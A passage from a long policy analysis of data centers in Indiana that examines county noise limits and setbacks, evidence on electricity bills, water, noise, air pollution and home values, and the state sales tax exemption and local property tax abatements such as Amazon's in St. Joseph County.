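|---|---|---|---|---|
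| Elkhart, November | 250 feet | 61 decibels | 45 decibels | 1,580 feet |
| Franklin, August | 300 feet | 59 decibels | 50 decibels | 890 feet |
| Shelby, June | 500 feet | 55 decibels | 40 decibels | 2,810 feet |

The calculation assumes that the unit runs at the same level day and night, that inspectors measure the sound at the property line, and that the two types of decibel reading are comparable. It leaves out walls, trees, soft ground, wind and echoes. Walls and soft ground would usually shorten the distance needed, while wind blowing toward the neighbors could lengthen it.

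A real data center also has many cooling units. Ten identical units close together would be 10 decibels louder than one, and their sound would not fall to 45 decibels until 5,000 feet away, nearly a mile. Near a long row of units, sound fades more slowly with distance than it does from a single point.

A company relying on distance alone would need about 230 acres to meet Elkhart County's nighttime noise limit with one 75-decibel unit in the middle of a square site. It would need about six acres to meet only the 250-foot setback.

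The company could instead make the unit quieter. At 250 feet, it would have to cut the noise by 16 decibels, or about 97% of the sound power. Slower fans, enclosures and sound walls might achieve this, at a cost. A noise limit therefore lets the company choose between buying land and buying quieter equipment, while a setback alone gives it no reason to make the equipment quieter.

### Do strict rules protect residents or keep data centers out?

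Supporters of regulation think clear rules let a county accept a suitable project and refuse a bad one. LaPorte County Commissioner Connie Gramarossa said data centers had to be "put in the right spot" and suggested the Kingsbury Industrial Park. In DeKalb County, resident Matt Malott came to the commissioners' special meeting worried about zoning, costs to taxpayers and what would happen if a data center failed. After about two hours of public questions, he felt more comfortable because the rules at least set boundaries.

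Heather Huntington, Owen County's planning administrator, argued for an ordinance over a ban. Huntington told Indiana Public Media that a well-written ordinance could protect residents better if the state later limits counties' power to prohibit data centers. In Posey County, Jason Naab, who has a farm near possible data center sites, also wanted a strong ordinance because so much was still unknown. Naab worried that the proposed rules had no upper limit on size, according to WNIN (2026).

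Other residents think regulation is too lenient. Eric Beal urged the LaPorte County commissioners to keep data centers out of the community altogether. The ordinance can't do that because it covers only unincorporated land, and the cities of LaPorte and Michigan City have both approved projects.

Rules are also ineffective if a company can easily afford the fines for breaking them. The AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions*, a policy guide from a research group critical of the AI industry, calls a $1,000 fine in Benton County, Arkansas too small for a billion-dollar company. It recommends letting local governments revoke a data center's permit or certificate of occupancy.

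Franklin County's draft would allow both fines and revocation of a data center's certificate of occupancy for excessive noise. A company that exceeded the noise limit would normally have 48 hours to correct the problem. After that, each day would count as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $2,500 for the first and $7,500 for each later one. A full year of violations could cost about $2.7 million, less than 0.1% of the cost of a $4 billion campus like Sabey's in Indianapolis, so a company might decide to pay. Revocation is the stronger threat, and the county could begin proceedings if the noise continued for more than 14 days after the deadline.

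A developer might answer that some ordinances are effectively bans, and Shelby County's June draft strongly supports this argument. The Shelby County Plan Commission (2026) proposed to prohibit data centers on prime farmland and on lots larger than 200 acres, and to limit each building to 40,000 square feet. Data centers would also have to be at least 1,300 feet from homes, schools, churches and farm operations. A company would need a rezoning even if its land was already zoned industrial.

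The draft's rule for exhaust stacks, including those on backup generators, is even harder to satisfy. A stack would have to be 1,000 feet from every neighboring property and 2,000 feet from any residential, commercial or agricultural district. The largest lot the county allows is 200 acres, or about 2,950 feet across if it is square. If land zoned for agriculture adjoined just one side, the stack would have to be 2,000 feet from that side and 1,000 feet from the opposite one. That adds up to 3,000 feet, so the stack could not legally be built anywhere on the lot.

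The draft offers ways around this. Neighbors could agree to reduce a setback by up to half, the board of zoning appeals could grant a variance, and a long, narrow lot might work if the neighboring lots were industrial. The county revised the draft twice before the vote scheduled for August 17. Calderella (2026) told the plan commission in *RZ 26-11 Data Center Overlay District* that the final version included changes commission members had requested, so the distances may have changed.

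Parke County's commissioners were more open about their aims, since they turned to strict conditions only after their attorney advised against a ban. GIANT fm reported that a data center would need its own power supply and an enclosed cooling loop. A large company might be able to meet both conditions, but few would choose to if a neighboring county offered a grid connection.

The best way to judge a strict rule is to ask whether a company could meet it by spending more on the project. A company could meet a 45-decibel limit this way if quieter equipment and sound walls are enough, and neighbors can measure the noise. On many sites, no amount of spending would satisfy Shelby County's stack rule, because a lot 2,950 feet wide is too narrow. A county can find such problems before it adopts an ordinance by drawing the required distances on a map of its industrial land and checking whether any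 buildable site is left.

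## What does the evidence say about electricity, water and noise?

Starke County cited water, the electrical grid and noise as reasons for its ban. Opponents elsewhere also cite higher electric bills, air pollution, lost farmland and falling home values. The evidence for these concerns is strongest on water, at least for data centers that cool by evaporation. Studies disagree about how data centers have affected electric bills so far, but they largely agree on what could make the effect worse. There is much less evidence on noise and home values.

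### How a data center can raise or lower other people's bills

A utility has to pay for its power plants and wires however much electricity it sells, and it recovers these fixed costs through its rates. A large new customer helps pay them, which can lower the price for everyone. But if the utility has to build a lot to serve that customer, the price can go up.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour toward those costs. A data center then buys another 3 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about what Google's planned 390-megawatt campus in Monrovia would use running at 90% of full power. If serving the data center adds $200 million a year to the utility's costs, the charge falls to 9.2 cents. If it adds $400 million, the charge rises to 10.8 cents. If the utility spends the $200 million but the data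 center never opens, the other customers pay 12 cents.

Watten, a researcher at EPRI, an institute that utilities largely fund, told Fortune (2026) that this last situation could make data centers raise prices in a way they had not before.

The example assumes that everyone pays the same rate. In practice, regulators divide a utility's costs among groups of customers, such as households, stores and factories. The utility proposes a division, and the groups respond with their own proposals. Large data centers can afford to hire experts in cost allocation, according to an article from the University of Florida. Households usually depend on a public advocate, which in Indiana is the Office of Utility Consumer Counselor.

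Bills can also rise through the wholesale market, where utilities buy power from generators. When demand grows, more expensive plants have to run, and other buyers also pay the higher price. So a data center can raise its neighbors' bills even if it pays for every wire and transformer it needs.

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modeled 371 announced projects in Texas with a total demand of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, the projects raised residential costs by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $16.40 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Wholesale prices accounted for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for the rest. Building new gas plants near the data centers reduced the increase to 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour.

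The same growth would probably have a smaller effect through wholesale prices in Indiana, because the state's big utilities own many of their power plants and rely less on the market than Texas retailers do. The utilities would still have to pay for any new plants.

### The Google and Amazon power deals

In October 2026 the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission approved a $737.3 million plan by AES Indiana, the Indianapolis utility, to power the Monrovia campus. The companies said Google would cover all the costs. Critics fear that AES will pass $74 million in transmission upgrades on to its other customers, according to Indiana Public Media.

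The projected benefits are much larger than the disputed sum. *Indiana report details $825 million in data center tax breaks* (Smith and Bonilla Muñiz, 2026) describes estimates in the Indiana Finance Authority's December report that the Google deal would save existing AES customers $770 million and that a similar arrangement with Amazon would save Northern Indiana Public Service Co. (NIPSCO) customers roughly $1 billion. If the AES estimate is right, AES customers would come out almost $700 million ahead even if they paid for all of the disputed upgrades.

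These are projections, and they depend on Google and Amazon paying for the power as planned. Outsiders can't easily check them, because utilities often redact the important numbers in such agreements as business secrets. The report also cautions that customers elsewhere in the state might not see similar savings.

The report disputed claims that data centers were raising other customers' bills. But it also said the state could not yet quantify the effect "with precision" and would need more utility filings and rate-case data to do so, according to WBAA. Without that data, the state can't confirm or rule out that data centers have raised bills.

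Michael-Paul Hart, the Indianapolis councilor who opposed Google's earlier project in his district, said he could not get the electric utility AES to promise that other customers' rates would not rise (*Indianapolis Monthly's Getting To The Bottom Of The Data Center Boom*).

### Have data centers already raised bills?

Indiana's residential electricity price rose 11.5% between May 2024 and May 2025, compared with about 6.5% nationally, according to Axios' *Indiana electricity costs rise amid data center boom* (2025). Heatmap reported that the consulting firm Synapse Energy Economics found households paid an average of $28 more a month in 2025 than in 2024.

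Data centers are unlikely to be the main cause. ERI estimates that they used only about 1% of the state's electricity in 2025. Demand from data centers in other states may have contributed, since Indiana's utilities belong to MISO and PJM, regional grids that each cover many states.

National studies of past prices have reached different conclusions:

- EPRI (2026) found that data centers had caused average retail rates to fall modestly.
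- Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Growth?*, studied data centers that opened from 2010 to 2024 and found that they raised residential rates by 2.1%, or about $3 on a $150 bill. Average rates rose more at investor-owned utilities, the type that serves most of Indiana, but less where the new demand made better use of existing equipment.
- Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania examined 385 data centers and 42 utilities. They estimated that data centers added between 2020 and 2025 raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, according to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. For a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours, that is $1.70 a month. They found no discernible increase from the big technology companies' own data centers.

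The industry's position is closest to EPRI's. The consulting firm E3, in a review commissioned by the Data Center Coalition, found no historical evidence that data centers were driving up residential electricity costs. It attributed the increases to inflation, aging equipment, natural gas prices and other causes. But E3 still attributed about half of the recent rise in PJM's capacity prices to data centers, according to the Data Center Coalition's *New Report Finds No Evidence Data Centers are Driving Higher Residential Electricity* (2026). Capacity prices are what utilities pay to ensure that enough power plants will be available when demand peaks, and customers eventually bear the cost.

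#### The Cornell study

The most worrying evidence for households is a Cornell University study in *Nature Energy*. The researchers analyzed growth in demand and infrastructure on four major U.S. grids between 2020 and 2025, and data from 4,000 existing and proposed data centers. Annual spending on the four grids rose from $2 billion to $34.2 billion over that time, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*.

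For 2025, the researchers compared the infrastructure costs each group caused with what it paid. Data centers caused $8.25 billion in costs and paid about $3 billion, while households caused just under $3.5 billion and paid more than $16 billion. They blamed old formulas that divide costs according to past consumption, so a data center that has not opened yet pays little toward the lines being built for it.

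Data centers therefore paid about $5.25 billion too little, while households paid at least $12.5 billion too much. Even if households had covered that entire shortfall, it would explain less than half of their overpayment. The rest must have come from costs that other customers caused or from other features of the formulas.

The study also estimated that data centers had raised 2025 wholesale prices by almost 20% in the southern part of California's Bay Area and by nearly 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth. It found no significant change in New York. In some cases, cost increases were 76% larger for rural and lower-income residents than for people in cities.

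It is unclear how much of this applies to Indiana. The places CBS News mentions are in California, Texas, New York and the PJM region. If those are the study's four grids, it covers the part of Indiana in PJM but not the part in MISO.

The Cornell results don't necessarily contradict EPRI's. Households can pay too much for new transmission lines while their overall rates fall, if data centers pay for a large share of the older equipment. The studies of past prices cover a time when data centers were a small part of electricity demand in most states, so those studies can't show what happens when one campus uses as much power as a large city.

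A county restriction does little to protect residents from higher electricity rates. Utilities generally charge the same rates across their territory, and regional grids share some costs across state lines. The Cornell researchers found that customers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania had helped pay for grid upgrades tied to data centers in Virginia. Starke County's residents could also help pay for a data center in another county. Concern about higher bills is therefore a better reason for state rules on who pays than for a ban in one county.

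### Why ERI's electricity forecast looks too low

ERI says that Indiana's data centers could use more than 6.5 terawatt-hours (6.5 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity a year by 2030, up from about one terawatt-hour in 2025. This would raise their share of the state's demand from about 1% to more than 6%, according to Indiana Public Media.

The statewide forecast of 6.5 terawatt-hours a year equals an average load of about 740 megawatts. Yet ERI also says that one hyperscale campus can need more than 1,000 megawatts. A 1,000-megawatt campus running at full load all year would use almost 8.8 terawatt-hours, more than the forecast for the whole state.

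The forecast probably comes from a University of Virginia project on Great Lakes data centers, which ERI's fact sheet cites. The economist Ferreira (2025) explains the method in *Economic, Fiscal and Energy-related Impacts of Data Centers in the Great Lakes*. The researchers took existing and planned data centers from a commercial database, then estimated how quickly the planned ones would open and how much of their capacity they would use.

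Indiana's existing data centers used only 39% of their capacity, the lowest rate in the region. The average hyperscale data center in the study had a capacity of 46 megawatts. Google's Monrovia campus would be more than eight times that size, and Amazon's 2,250-megawatt New Carlisle campus almost 49 times. Ferreira also notes that data centers for AI training run closer to full capacity, so the 39% figure is a poor estimate for them.

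New Carlisle would use about 7.7 terawatt-hours a year even at 39% utilization, so low utilization alone can't explain the forecast. The forecast must leave out part of the campus or assume that much of it won't be running by 2030.

Other forecasts are much higher. *Powering Intelligence*, a set of EPRI projections by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, puts data centers above 20% of Indiana's electricity use by 2030 in its medium scenario, or roughly 25 terawatt-hours if other demand stays about the same. The utility Indiana Michigan Power has estimated that the data centers coming to northern Indiana will use more electricity by 2030 than all the state's households, according to Axios (2025). Those households bought 33.2 terawatt-hours in one recent year, Government Technology reported.

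| Data centers included | Terawatt-hours a year |
|---|---|
| Google, Monrovia, at 90% of capacity | 3.1 |
| All in Indiana in 2030, ERI | More than 6.5 |
| Amazon, New Carlisle, at 39% of capacity | 7.7 |
| Amazon, New Carlisle, at 90% of capacity | 17.7 |
| All in Indiana in 2030, EPRI medium scenario | About 25 |
| Northern Indiana in 2030, Indiana Michigan Power | More than 33 |

The 17.7 figure comes from *Data Centers in Indiana and the Midwest*, in which two Ball State University researchers, Attallah and Warrner, modeled a campus of New Carlisle's size. The largest projection is from Inskeep (2026) of the Citizens Action Coalition, which opposes the current expansion. He says big technology companies could use twice as much electricity as all Indiana households by about 2032.

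The high forecasts could also be wrong. Blanford and colleagues warn against treating data centers' announced capacity as a forecast of near-term peak demand, since new sites take time to fill and some can use less power when the grid is short. Companies may also cancel projects. Still, ERI's figure is best treated as a low estimate, and a county official who relied on it could badly underestimate how much new power the state will need.

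### How much water does a data center use?

How much water a data center uses depends mostly on how it gets rid of heat. In evaporative cooling, water absorbs heat and some of it evaporates, so the operator has to keep adding more. A closed-loop system circulates the same liquid past the servers and through equipment that cools it again. If that equipment uses fans and outdoor air, the site needs little water after the first fill, but it usually needs more electricity.

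Some data centers use both a closed loop around the servers and an evaporative tower outside. A developer's promise of a "closed loop" therefore doesn't rule out evaporative cooling, and a county also needs to ask how the heat leaves the building.

Attallah and Warrner use 2.4 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of computing for a heavily evaporative cooling system, 1.9 for a typical mixed system and 0.7 for an efficient hybrid or air-cooled one. For computing equipment drawing a steady 100 megawatts, these rates equal about 1.5 million, 1.2 million and 440,000 gallons a day. They treat on-site water use as negligible where an operator has disclosed dry or closed-loop cooling.

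#### The state's 10% assumption

Indiana's water planners distinguish between the water a company withdraws and the water it consumes. A factory might withdraw a million gallons from a river and return most of it, leaving it available to users downstream. Water that evaporates counts as consumed because it does not return to the local supply.

The state's estimates assume that industrial facilities consume 10% of the water they withdraw and return the rest. Smith and Bonilla Muñiz report that data centers with evaporative cooling can lose roughly 80%, according to the Finance Authority's report. If one of these data centers withdraws a million gallons, planners would expect it to consume 100,000, but it might consume 800,000, eight times as much.

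Indiana's water is scarcest from July through September, when data centers need the most cooling and electricity demand peaks. According to the report, data centers might use a small share of the state's water and still strain a particular river, aquifer or utility.

Indiana Connects, an industry group run by the Data Center Coalition, advertises that some Indiana data centers use no water for cooling up to 98% of the time. An essay in WVPE's *Michiana Chronicles* (2026) pointed out that the claim leaves out how much water they use during the other 2%. That is about 175 hours a year, probably on the hottest days, when the local supply is likely to be under the most pressure. A site like this could have low annual use and still need a large water connection.

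#### Misleading water figures

Some claims against data centers are also misleading. An infographic from the Indiana Geological and Water Survey (2024) put the average U.S. data center's water use at 449 million gallons a day, almost as much as all Indiana households use. Attallah and Warrner cite a range of one million to five million gallons a day for a typical large data center. Even at their highest rate of water use per megawatt, a data center would need almost 30,000 megawatts of computing to use 449 million gallons a day. That is most of the data center capacity that EPRI estimates the entire country had in 2024. The infographic probably used a national total as the average for one building.

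Amazon's data center and a General Motors battery plant in New Carlisle have permission to use up to 24 million gallons a day from the Kankakee aquifer, according to the Citizens Action Coalition's *AI Data Center Build Out Creates Unprecedented Risk to Hoosiers*. This is an upper limit for two very different facilities, so it does not show how much water the data center uses. Measurements of actual withdrawals in a dry August would be much more useful to a county writing its own rules.

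#### Water used at power plants

Coal, gas and nuclear plants also use water for cooling. The Finance Authority's report found that the plants supplying a data center typically consume more water than the data center does. A closed-loop system with dry cooling can save water at the data center but increase water use at a power plant, because it needs more electricity.

A county might reasonably accept that trade if its aquifer is strained and the power plant is on a large river. The trade would be worse if the data center and the power plant drew on the same supply. A strict local water limit protects local wells, but it does not account for the data center's total effect on Indiana's water.

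### How loud are data centers?

Most of the noise comes from cooling equipment, which can run day and night. Hart told Indianapolis Monthly that Google's proposed data center in his district would have produced 80 decibels "all day, every day," about as loud as a vacuum cleaner. Google later withdrew the project, so nobody could check his claim by measuring the noise.

His figure is also hard to interpret without a distance. A sound of 80 decibels at 50 feet from a single source would fall to about 60 decibels at 500 feet in open air. At the property line, 80 decibels would be 15 decibels above the limit in Indianapolis's draft rules.

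The Finance Authority reported that the available evidence showed noise from data centers to be comparable to noise from similar industries, according to WBAA. That may be true, but for someone who has lived next to a soybean field, the relevant comparison is with the sound level before construction.

Noise rules can miss the low-frequency noise that concerns Starke County. They commonly use A-weighted decibels, which give less weight to low-pitched sounds because people hear them less well. At 63 hertz, a deep hum, the adjustment subtracts about 26 decibels. A 70-decibel hum at that pitch would register as about 44 and meet a nighttime limit of 45, even though people could hear it clearly. Low-pitched sound also passes through walls more easily. A county worried about a hum should set a separate limit for low frequencies.

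The WVPE essayist described driving past the "noise and lights" of Amazon's New Carlisle campus, but gave no sound level. Other counties would learn much more from measurements at neighboring homes there, taken at night with the cooling equipment under heavy load, than from a developer's model or an opponent's estimate. The measurements would need to separate the data center's noise from construction and traffic noise.

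### Do data centers pollute the air?

Many data centers have backup diesel generators, which emit exhaust on site during outages and tests. Data centers also add to pollution from power plants, which may be far away, by increasing demand for electricity. Indiana Public Media reported that, according to ERI, several Indiana utilities plan to serve data centers by building gas plants or keeping coal plants open.

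A Harvard-led study in *Nature Sustainability* estimated the emissions from the electricity used by 403 hyperscale U.S. data centers. They used about 82 terawatt-hours between May 2024 and April 2025, about 54% of it from fossil fuels, and generating it emitted 25.7 million metric tons of carbon dioxide, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Large data centers used nearly 2% of U.S. electricity, Harvard-led study estimates*. The researchers used satellite images to help find the sites and federal data to estimate emissions from regional grids.

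At the same average rate, generating ERI's 6.5 terawatt-hours would emit about 2 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, and running New Carlisle at 90% of capacity would emit about 5.5 million. Emissions in Indiana could be higher because the state relies heavily on coal. They would be lower if the companies paid for clean power that would not otherwise exist.

The study did not measure health effects, which the researchers plan to examine next. Power plants also release fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which put people living near or downwind of the plants at risk. Residents of a county that bans data centers can still breathe pollution from a plant that supplies one elsewhere.

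Backup generators are easier for a county to regulate because they are on site. According to the Finance Authority's report, their effects are comparable to those of similar industries, but a large campus can have many generators close together. The risk to neighbors depends on how many there are, how often they run, what pollution controls they have and how far away people live, so a statewide average would not show the risk at a particular site.

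### Farmland and home values

Data centers take up a small part of Indiana's land. If the 37 that were planned or under construction at the start of 2026 used 500 acres each, they would cover about 29 square miles, or less than 0.1% of the state. A 500-acre campus would take up about 0.9% of Ohio County, the state's smallest.

The loss can still matter a lot locally. A campus may take the best fields in a township or land that a farmer has rented for years, and it may need new power lines across other farms. ERI also warns that data centers sometimes displace wetlands. But total acreage is a weak argument for a countywide ban, since a county could instead direct data centers to industrial land or protect its best soil. The argument about rural character doesn't depend on acreage, because people can object to a huge building even if it uses little of the county's farmland.

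A developer's exhibit filed with the City of Indianapolis in early 2026 lists a home-value analysis by the real estate firm Integra Realty Resources and a George Mason University study of 2023 home sales in Northern Virginia. Results from Northern Virginia may not apply to rural Indiana. Northern Virginia has a very large data center industry and strong housing demand, both of which could hide an effect on homes next to a particular site.

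A useful Indiana study would compare sales near a data center with sales of similar homes farther away, both before and after residents learned of the project. It would also need to separate the effect of the building from the effect of the land deal. A house beside a data center might lose value because of noise, while a neighboring farm gained value because another developer might want to buy it. Indiana had no hyperscale data centers before 2019, so researchers would have few sales to study, especially in rural areas.

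## Do data centers pay the places that accept them?

A large data center can bring in tens of millions of dollars a year in property tax, but the amount depends heavily on the deal local officials sign. St. Joseph County agreed to give up roughly three-quarters of the property tax on Amazon's New Carlisle campus. Kokomo gave up none in its October 2026 deal with the developer Digital Realty. The state also lets data centers avoid its 7% sales tax, which saved them $825 million between 2019 and mid-2026.

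### The sales tax exemption and local abatements

The sales tax exemption comes from the Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1405* (2019). It covers nearly everything a data center needs to operate, including servers, software, cooling systems, backup generators and electricity. Companies still pay the tax on equipment and power they use for administration. The exemption also covers replacements, so a company that saves $70 million on $1 billion of servers can save again when it replaces them a few years later.

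To qualify for the exemption, a company has to invest at least $25 million within five years in a county of up to 50,000 people, $100 million in one of up to 100,000, or $150 million in a larger county. The Indiana Economic Development Corporation (IEDC), the state agency that recruits businesses, decides which companies get it. The exemption can last up to 25 years, or up to 50 if the investment reaches $750 million.

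One version of the bill also required companies to buy at least 75% of their construction materials, labor and professional services from Indiana vendors, according to the Indiana Chamber's *House Bill 1405*. The final act has no such rule.

The same act made it easier for local governments to waive property tax on servers and other equipment. Previously they could do this only in special technology districts, and the deadline for creating new ones had passed at the start of 2017. The act dropped the district requirement. A county, city or town council can now agree to waive the tax for any company that invests at least $25 million and pays workers at the site at least 125% of the county's average wage. The act doesn't limit how many years the waiver can last. Councils can also abate the tax on the buildings.

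A county can abate equipment tax only on unincorporated land, so a company building inside a city has to negotiate an abatement with the city. Local budgets bear the cost of abatements, and a county council can refuse to grant them. It can't stop the state from granting the sales tax exemption, but the state bears that cost.

### Who received the $825 million?

Lawmakers ordered a study of these tax breaks in House Enrolled Act 1406, which set a deadline of November 1, 2026. The Indiana Finance Authority and the IEDC published their 102-page report a month late, on December 1. Smith and Bonilla Muñiz listed the companies that had reported savings. Dividing each amount by the 7% tax rate shows roughly how much the company bought:

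| Company | Sales tax exempted | Approximate purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $611 million | $8.7 billion |
| Hatchworks | $172 million | $2.5 billion |
| DX Hammond Opco | $28.4 million | $406 million |
| Blocke | $12.3 million | $176 million |
| Digital Egg, two projects | $1.4 million | $20 million |

Hatchworks is a subsidiary of Google, according to CNBC's *In race to attract data centers, states forfeit hundreds of millions*, so Amazon and Google together received about 95% of the total. Amazon's savings grew from $50.5 million in 2024 to $561 million in 2025.

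The total will keep rising. Ten projects have received the exemption, WBAA reported, and eight of them have expected investments of more than $1 billion each. Several have no reported purchases yet. Ohio, which has a similar exemption, forecast a cost of $136 million for 2025. The actual cost was about $1.6 billion, according to CBS News' *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected*.

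In 2024 the Indiana legislature's research agency estimated that companies could buy between $2.2 billion and $13.2 billion of initial equipment under the exemption. The tax on those purchases would be between $154 million and $924 million. The $2.2 billion described as a shortfall in Muncie Voice's *Data Center Tax Breaks Could Leave Indiana $2.2 billion Short*, a repost of a 2025 article, is probably the low estimate of purchases rather than of lost tax.

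Indiana could have published a total much sooner, because the 2019 act requires each company to tell the IEDC every year how much tax it avoided. But the agency did not have to study the statewide effects until 2030. Nobody has published a statewide total for local abatements. DeLaney, an Indianapolis Democrat on the House tax committee, said that without this information lawmakers were "legislating in the dark to some extent."

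### What return does the state expect?

The IEDC estimates the return on each project before it offers incentives. In one example from the December report, it projected a 2.26% return to the state from a data center in central Indiana and 3.77% from a nearby advanced manufacturing plant. With local revenue included, the projected returns were 4.52% and 9.38%.

By these estimates, Indiana would see a net gain from both projects, but a much larger one from the factory. The difference matters most where a data center and a factory would compete for the same land or electricity. If no manufacturer is interested, the data center's smaller gain may still be worthwhile. Two projects are also too few to show how data centers and factories compare across the state.

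The agencies called the estimates conservative because the IEDC subtracts incentives from projected revenue. But about 93% of the state's projected net revenue from the data center over 25 years would come from income taxes linked to its employees, construction workers and construction activity. The projection assumes no additional corporate income tax from the company. The projected revenue would be too high if many of those workers would have had other jobs in Indiana anyway.

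In 2025 the state's IEDC agreed to pay Boston Consulting Group $1.275 million to study whether data centers "provide sufficient return on investment for Indiana," according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Cost of IEDC consulting contract for data center study tops $1.2M*. Yet according to the December 2026 report, Indiana had not comprehensively analyzed the economic impact of the data centers it supports.

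### Would the companies have come anyway?

The agencies argue that the $825 million isn't necessarily lost revenue. They use "but-for" reasoning, which assumes that the projects would not have come to Indiana but for the tax break. If the assumption is right, the state could never have collected the sales tax, and any other tax the projects bring in is a gain.

Suppose two companies each buy $1 billion of equipment in Indiana. Each saves $70 million in sales tax and generates $10 million in other state taxes. If neither would have come without the exemption, the state gains $20 million. But if one would have come anyway, the state would have collected $80 million without the exemption. It collects $20 million with it, so the exemption costs the state $60 million.

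The IEDC's evidence comes partly from the industry. According to WBAA, the agency learned in discussions with owners and developers that large data centers "would likely never locate within the state" without the exemption. These companies know much more than the state about what they would accept, but they have a reason to say they need the exemption.

Their claim is plausible, because a company that dislikes Indiana's terms can choose among many other states. CNBC counted 37 states with sales tax exemptions specifically for data centers. Indiana also had no hyperscale data centers before it created its exemption. But we can't tell from that comparison how much was due to the tax break and how much to the AI boom, since developers' inquiries to the IEDC increased after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

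DeLaney rejects "out of hand" the assumption that the companies would not have come without the full tax exemption. He thinks the industry wants so many sites that companies would pay something for them. Focal News' *Indiana Data Centers Skirt $825 Million in State Taxes, Report Finds* (2026) quotes him asking whether the companies would have stayed away if Indiana had exempted them from 90% of the tax instead of 100%. If Amazon had accepted a 90% exemption and bought the same equipment, the state would have collected about $61 million from it so far.

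Even if Amazon would have refused to pay the full 7%, it might have agreed to pay 0.7%. That is a better objection than denying that tax breaks matter. The agencies suggested that lawmakers adopt the but-for method and estimate how much investment the exemption attracts. That estimate would be more useful if it also covered smaller exemptions.

#### How the state could test its claim

Researchers could compare similar states that introduced, reduced or ended their exemptions at different times. They would look for changes in where companies built after each state changed its rules, while accounting for differences in land, electricity prices and available power. The IEDC could also ask each applicant for evidence of competing sites and offers before making an award. This would be better than relying on the company's word, though it would not prove what the company would have done without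 the award.

The state could also offer new applicants a partial exemption. If companies kept applying, the full exemption was probably unnecessary. A sharp drop in applications would support the agencies' position, unless applications were also falling in other states.

In *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, written for Georgia's audit department, Justice and Shepherd (2025) examined the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. Data center activity that they attributed to the exemption generated an estimated $41.5 million in state tax in fiscal 2025, while the state gave up $474.2 million in sales tax, according to Biz New Orleans' *Louisiana Lands $81.6B in Data Centers but Tax Break Total Unknown*. Virginia's legislative auditors found that the state received about 48 cents in additional tax for every dollar of sales tax it gave up between fiscal 2014 and 2023.

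Both results make it harder to argue that exemptions easily pay for themselves. But they don't show how many of Indiana's projects would have come without an exemption. If a data center would have gone elsewhere without one, Indiana would never have collected the sales tax it avoided, so counting all of that tax as a loss exaggerates the cost.

In December 2026 the Citizens Action Coalition, AARP and Indiana Conservation Voters asked the legislature to repeal the exemption, according to WVPE's *Consumer groups push Indiana lawmakers to prioritize residents, environment over corporate profits* (2026). Repeal might save less than they hope, at least at first. Companies with existing awards have agreements with the IEDC, some lasting 50 years, and could argue that the state must honor them.

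### What St. Joseph County gets from Amazon

St. Joseph County's council approved local tax breaks for Amazon's data center campus, a project of more than $11 billion. Council member Randy Figg told Free Press Indiana that economic development officials had indicated in 2024 that Amazon would walk away without the tax breaks. He voted for them but now thinks Amazon would probably have stayed anyway.

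The county expects to collect $1.4 million a year in tax on the equipment in each building. It also collects about $1.15 million a year on the building itself, which should rise to $2.3 million when a 50% abatement expires in 2036. Amazon plans to build around 32 buildings.

The county puts the equipment abatement at about $7.2 million per building, but it is unclear from the published figure whether that is a yearly amount or the total over more than 30 years. It is almost certainly yearly. Amazon's abatements cost the county $38 million in the first half of 2026. If each building received $7.2 million for equipment and $1.15 million for the building itself each year, about nine buildings would account for that loss. If the $7.2 million covered 30 years, it would take about 55 buildings, far more than Amazon plans.

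| Estimated property tax per year, until 2036 | One building | 32 buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Collected on equipment | $1.4 million | $45 million |
| Collected on the building | $1.15 million | $37 million |
| Abated on equipment | $7.2 million | $230 million |
| Abated on the building | $1.15 million | $37 million |

With all 32 buildings in use, the county would collect about $82 million a year and give up about $267 million, or 77% of the full tax. After 2036 it would collect about $118 million a year and give up $230 million. These totals assume that every building contains equipment of similar value. The county will receive less until Amazon finishes the campus.

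By the same numbers, the deal brings the county an extra $82 million a year if Amazon would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and costs it $267 million a year if Amazon would have stayed anyway. Counting only property tax, and assuming the only alternative was no abatement, the deal was worth granting if the council thought there was at least a 77% chance that Amazon would leave without it. The council could also have offered a smaller abatement, which would have been worth granting even if that chance was lower.

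Jeff Rea, president of the South Bend Regional Chamber, defends the agreement, writing that the county had "played the long game" to secure lasting benefits, including more than 1,000 permanent jobs. Focal News reported a $143 million community package from Amazon for parks, schools and other local public works.

The tax terms partly support this defense, because the county's revenue from the buildings will double in 2036. But the abatement on equipment is about six times larger and will last into the 2050s, so the county will wait a long time for most of the tax.

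### How many jobs do data centers create?

The state study estimated that Amazon's campus would create 1,079 jobs, according to Focal News. That is about 34 per building, roughly in line with Virginia, where a typical 250,000-square-foot data center needs about 50 full-time workers once it is running. Building one takes about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction.

Other projects in Indiana promise fewer permanent jobs. Meta's data center in Jeffersonville would have 1,250 temporary construction jobs and 100 permanent ones. Muncie Voice reported that data center contracts in the state typically promised 8 to 50 jobs.

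Amazon has already avoided about $570,000 in state sales tax for each of its 1,079 expected jobs. With all 32 buildings in use, it would also avoid nearly $250,000 per job in local property tax each year. People who argue that Amazon would not have built there without the tax breaks would not count all of this as a cost, but permanent jobs alone are a weak justification for tax breaks this large.

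Michael Hicks, an economist at Ball State University, compared Texas counties that gained data centers with counties that did not. He found no measurable effect on total employment or incomes, during construction or later (Ball State Center for Business and Economic Research, *A Data Center Study*, 2025). Data centers of more than 100,000 square feet seemed to increase professional and technical employment on average, although there was no effect in many places.

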